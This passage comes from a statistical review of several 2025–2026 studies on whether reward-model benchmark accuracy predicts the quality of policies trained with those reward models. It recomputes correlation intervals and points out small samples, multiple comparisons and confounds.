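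RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so this result concerns differences among high scorers. It doesn't contradict the rough agreement between RewardBench and policy quality that Liu and colleagues found across a much wider range.

PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench in this comparison because its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts all came from Chatbot Arena. It would therefore probably predict policy quality less well for a policy trained for some other purpose.

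### How little nine policies can prove

The headline result of the study is a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena scores. (The overall accuracies in the table give 0.71, so the higher figure probably comes from a different version of the measure, such as one category of prompts.) To see how precise such a figure is, statisticians convert the correlation r to a quantity z whose error is easier to describe:

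z = ½ × log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

With n independent pairs of scores, the 95% interval for z, Fisher's z-transform of the correlation r, is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3). For r = 0.77, z is 1.02. With nine reward models the margin is 1.96 / √6 = 0.80, so z lies between 0.22 and 1.82, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. The true relationship could therefore be very close or barely useful. Raising the lower limit to 0.6 would take about 39 reward models, each with its own trained policy, if r stayed at 0.77.

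The interval is also valid only if the researchers chose their measure in advance, but they compared seven measures in seven categories of votes and five measures on five sets of checkable answers, 74 combinations in all. A single measure with no relation to the votes would reach 0.77 by luck about 0.8% of the time. If all 74 were unrelated to the votes and independent of one another, at least one would reach 0.77 43% of the time. The measures overlap heavily, so the real risk is lower, though not zero.

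Without two of the reward models, Athene-70B and Athene-8B, the correlation for overall accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Several of the researchers behind PPE also built the Athene models, which may therefore suit Chatbot Arena's users particularly well.

### Six reward models and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy

Ma, Gao and colleagues (April 2026) ran a similar check in *Personalized RewardBench*, using PPO and a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Their benchmark tests whether reward models recognise what a particular person wants. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the person asking cares about. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy and helpfulness, though the answers written to avoid the points scored slightly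 lower. In the main test, the reward model sees only the question and the answers, so it has to guess what the person wants.

Ma and colleagues tested six reward models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, three from the Skywork family and three from InternLM2. They used each for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO without a KL penalty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then scored the policy's answers against the person's list of points. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects.

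| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Policy before training | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best policy with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate one, only slightly better than guessing, came a close second. A reward model of the same name and size had ruined two of Shang and colleagues' policies. Spearman's coefficient between accuracy and policy score is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, the interval for the PPO coefficient runs from about −0.63 to 0.91.

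Ma and colleagues describe accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. They emphasize another measure of ranking quality, NDCG, which was 0.93 for PPO. But NDCG depends mostly on getting the top of the list right. With their formula and six reward models, any ranking that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order, so a random ranking has at least a one in six chance of scoring that high. Their confidence intervals cover the accuracy of each reward model, so they don't show how uncertain the correlation is.

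Two of the six policies ended up worse than before PPO. With InternLM2-20B as the reward model, the score fell below 0.01 in two subjects and rose to 0.21 in the third, which looks more like a training failure than the result of correctly optimizing a mediocre reward model. Best-of-16 improved the scores with all six reward models. Adding a small KL penalty and repeating the runs would show whether the PPO ranking reflects the reward models at all.

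### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (February 2026) used PPO to train a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, with reward models that compare two answers and write out their reasons before picking the better one. The researchers suspected that such a reward model could often pick the right answer for a bad reason. For example, if it picks a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points, a policy trained with it may learn to write bullet points.

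The judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. Training with either one raised the reward steadily, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

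The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge both names the right winner and gives reasons that match the reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human comments where they existed, and decided whether a judge's reasons matched. On 53 examples that people also checked, its decisions agreed well with theirs.

The researchers then trained their own judges, rewarding some for correct verdicts and others only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. During PPO, a policy's answer earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed answer from another model and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. The last column shows the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

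| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, as released | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

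Across these six judges and, apparently, RRM-32B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.366 with policy results, and fidelity had one of 0.947. The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, because among the six judges in the table the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation, and a measure that flags the one judge that ruins a policy is useful, but the evidence that fidelity can do this comes from a single failure.

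Help from a stronger model could also explain why fidelity and policy quality rose together. The judges rewarded for their reasons learned from Gemini's explanations, while the other judges did not, and this may account for some of the improvement in their policies, regardless of what fidelity measures. The fidelity score also can't be calculated for an ordinary reward model, which gives a number without reasons.

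### Four judges and a 4-billion-parameter policy

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) also studies judges that explain themselves. The researchers trained four versions of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 judge. Two learned from human critiques of answers through earlier methods, and a third learned from them through the researchers' new method. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO for 100 steps. The judges' accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2.0 test chat answers, and IFEval tests instruction following.

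| Judge's training | Judge's accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | | 39.6 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| RC-GRPO (human critiques) | 66.6% | 40.2 | 18.9 | 83.6 |
| RM-NLHF (human critiques) | 67.2% | 40.4 | 19.7 | 84.1 |
| Verdicts only | 67.4% | 40.5 | 19.2 | 83.7 |
| EnGRICH (human critiques) | 70.3% | 42.8 | 21.4 | 87.1 |

The AlpacaEval scores are in the same order as the judges' accuracy, and the other two benchmarks differ only by swapping two neighbours. The correlation between accuracy and AlpacaEval score is 0.99, but three of the four judges are almost identical in accuracy, and so are their policies. When three points lie close together and a fourth lies far away, the coefficient is bound to be near 1 or −1, so the correlation effectively compares one judge with a cluster of three. An AlpacaEval win rate near 40% also has a standard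 error of about 1.7 points, much more than the differences within the cluster.

Three of the four policies scored slightly lower on IFEval after training than before, so the more accurate judges in the cluster didn't prevent a decline in the policy's ability to follow instructions. EnGRICH improves both the judge's reasoning and its accuracy, so Li and colleagues' results can't show which of the two helped the policy.

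### From a few policies to new ones

The next table applies the formula for z to the other three studies. Its intervals treat each reward model as an independent observation, but many of the models share a base model or training data, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The formula is also only approximate for Spearman coefficients.

| Study and measure | Policy and method | Reward models | Who scored the policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
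|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, PPE | 8B, DPO | 9 | People | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | 0.5B, best-of-16 | 6 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.26 (Spearman) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | 0.5B, PPO | 6 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| *R-Align*, accuracy | 8B, PPO | 7 | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| *R-Align*, fidelity | 8B, PPO | 7 | Eight benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

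A measure that fits a handful of policies well has usually been chosen as the best of several, and a measure chosen this way tends to do worse on new data. Accuracy on PPE's human votes has had something close to a second test. In *R-Align*, judges' accuracy on those votes had a correlation of only 0.22 with the PPO results. With seven judges, the interval is −0.64 to 0.83, so the earlier 0.77 could still be right, but this result doesn't support it. Fidelity has not been tested again with new judges and another policy. Even harm-aware accuracy, which Shang and colleagues derived from theory before testing it, clearly helped with only one of their four policies.

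Frick and colleagues acknowledge further doubts about whether a result from DPO carries over to PPO. Their reward models only had to rank 16 answers, so the experiment can't detect the effects of narrow score gaps or low reward variance. It also has no value model, and the reward model never scores answers from a policy that training has already changed.

PPE includes a measure meant to catch overoptimisation. It records how often the answer the reward model scores highest is correct, and whether that share starts to fall as the number of sampled answers rises from 1 to 32. On coding problems, it fell for many reward models. This measure didn't predict the DPO results well, but the researchers suggest that it may be more useful for methods that overoptimise more easily. They also say that choosing among 32 answers shifts the distribution about as much as PPO does. But the best-of-n formula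 gives a KL divergence of only 2.5 for 32 answers, whereas Chen and colleagues let PPO reach a KL divergence of 20, so a reward model could pass this test and still fail later in a PPO run.

GRPO is closer to PPO because it scores fresh answers throughout training, though its usual rescaling would hide differences in the scale of the scores. Li and colleagues omit that rescaling when they train the judges, but they don't specify in the main text which version they used to train the policies.

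A convincing test would choose the measure before training several dozen new policies with PPO. Training that many is expensive at 8 billion parameters but much cheaper at the size Ma and colleagues used, since their runs needed only four workstation GPUs. Human votes would remain the main expense. Frick and colleagues needed about 2,000 votes per policy to get intervals of plus or minus 10 points, and their best and worst policies were only 44 points apart.
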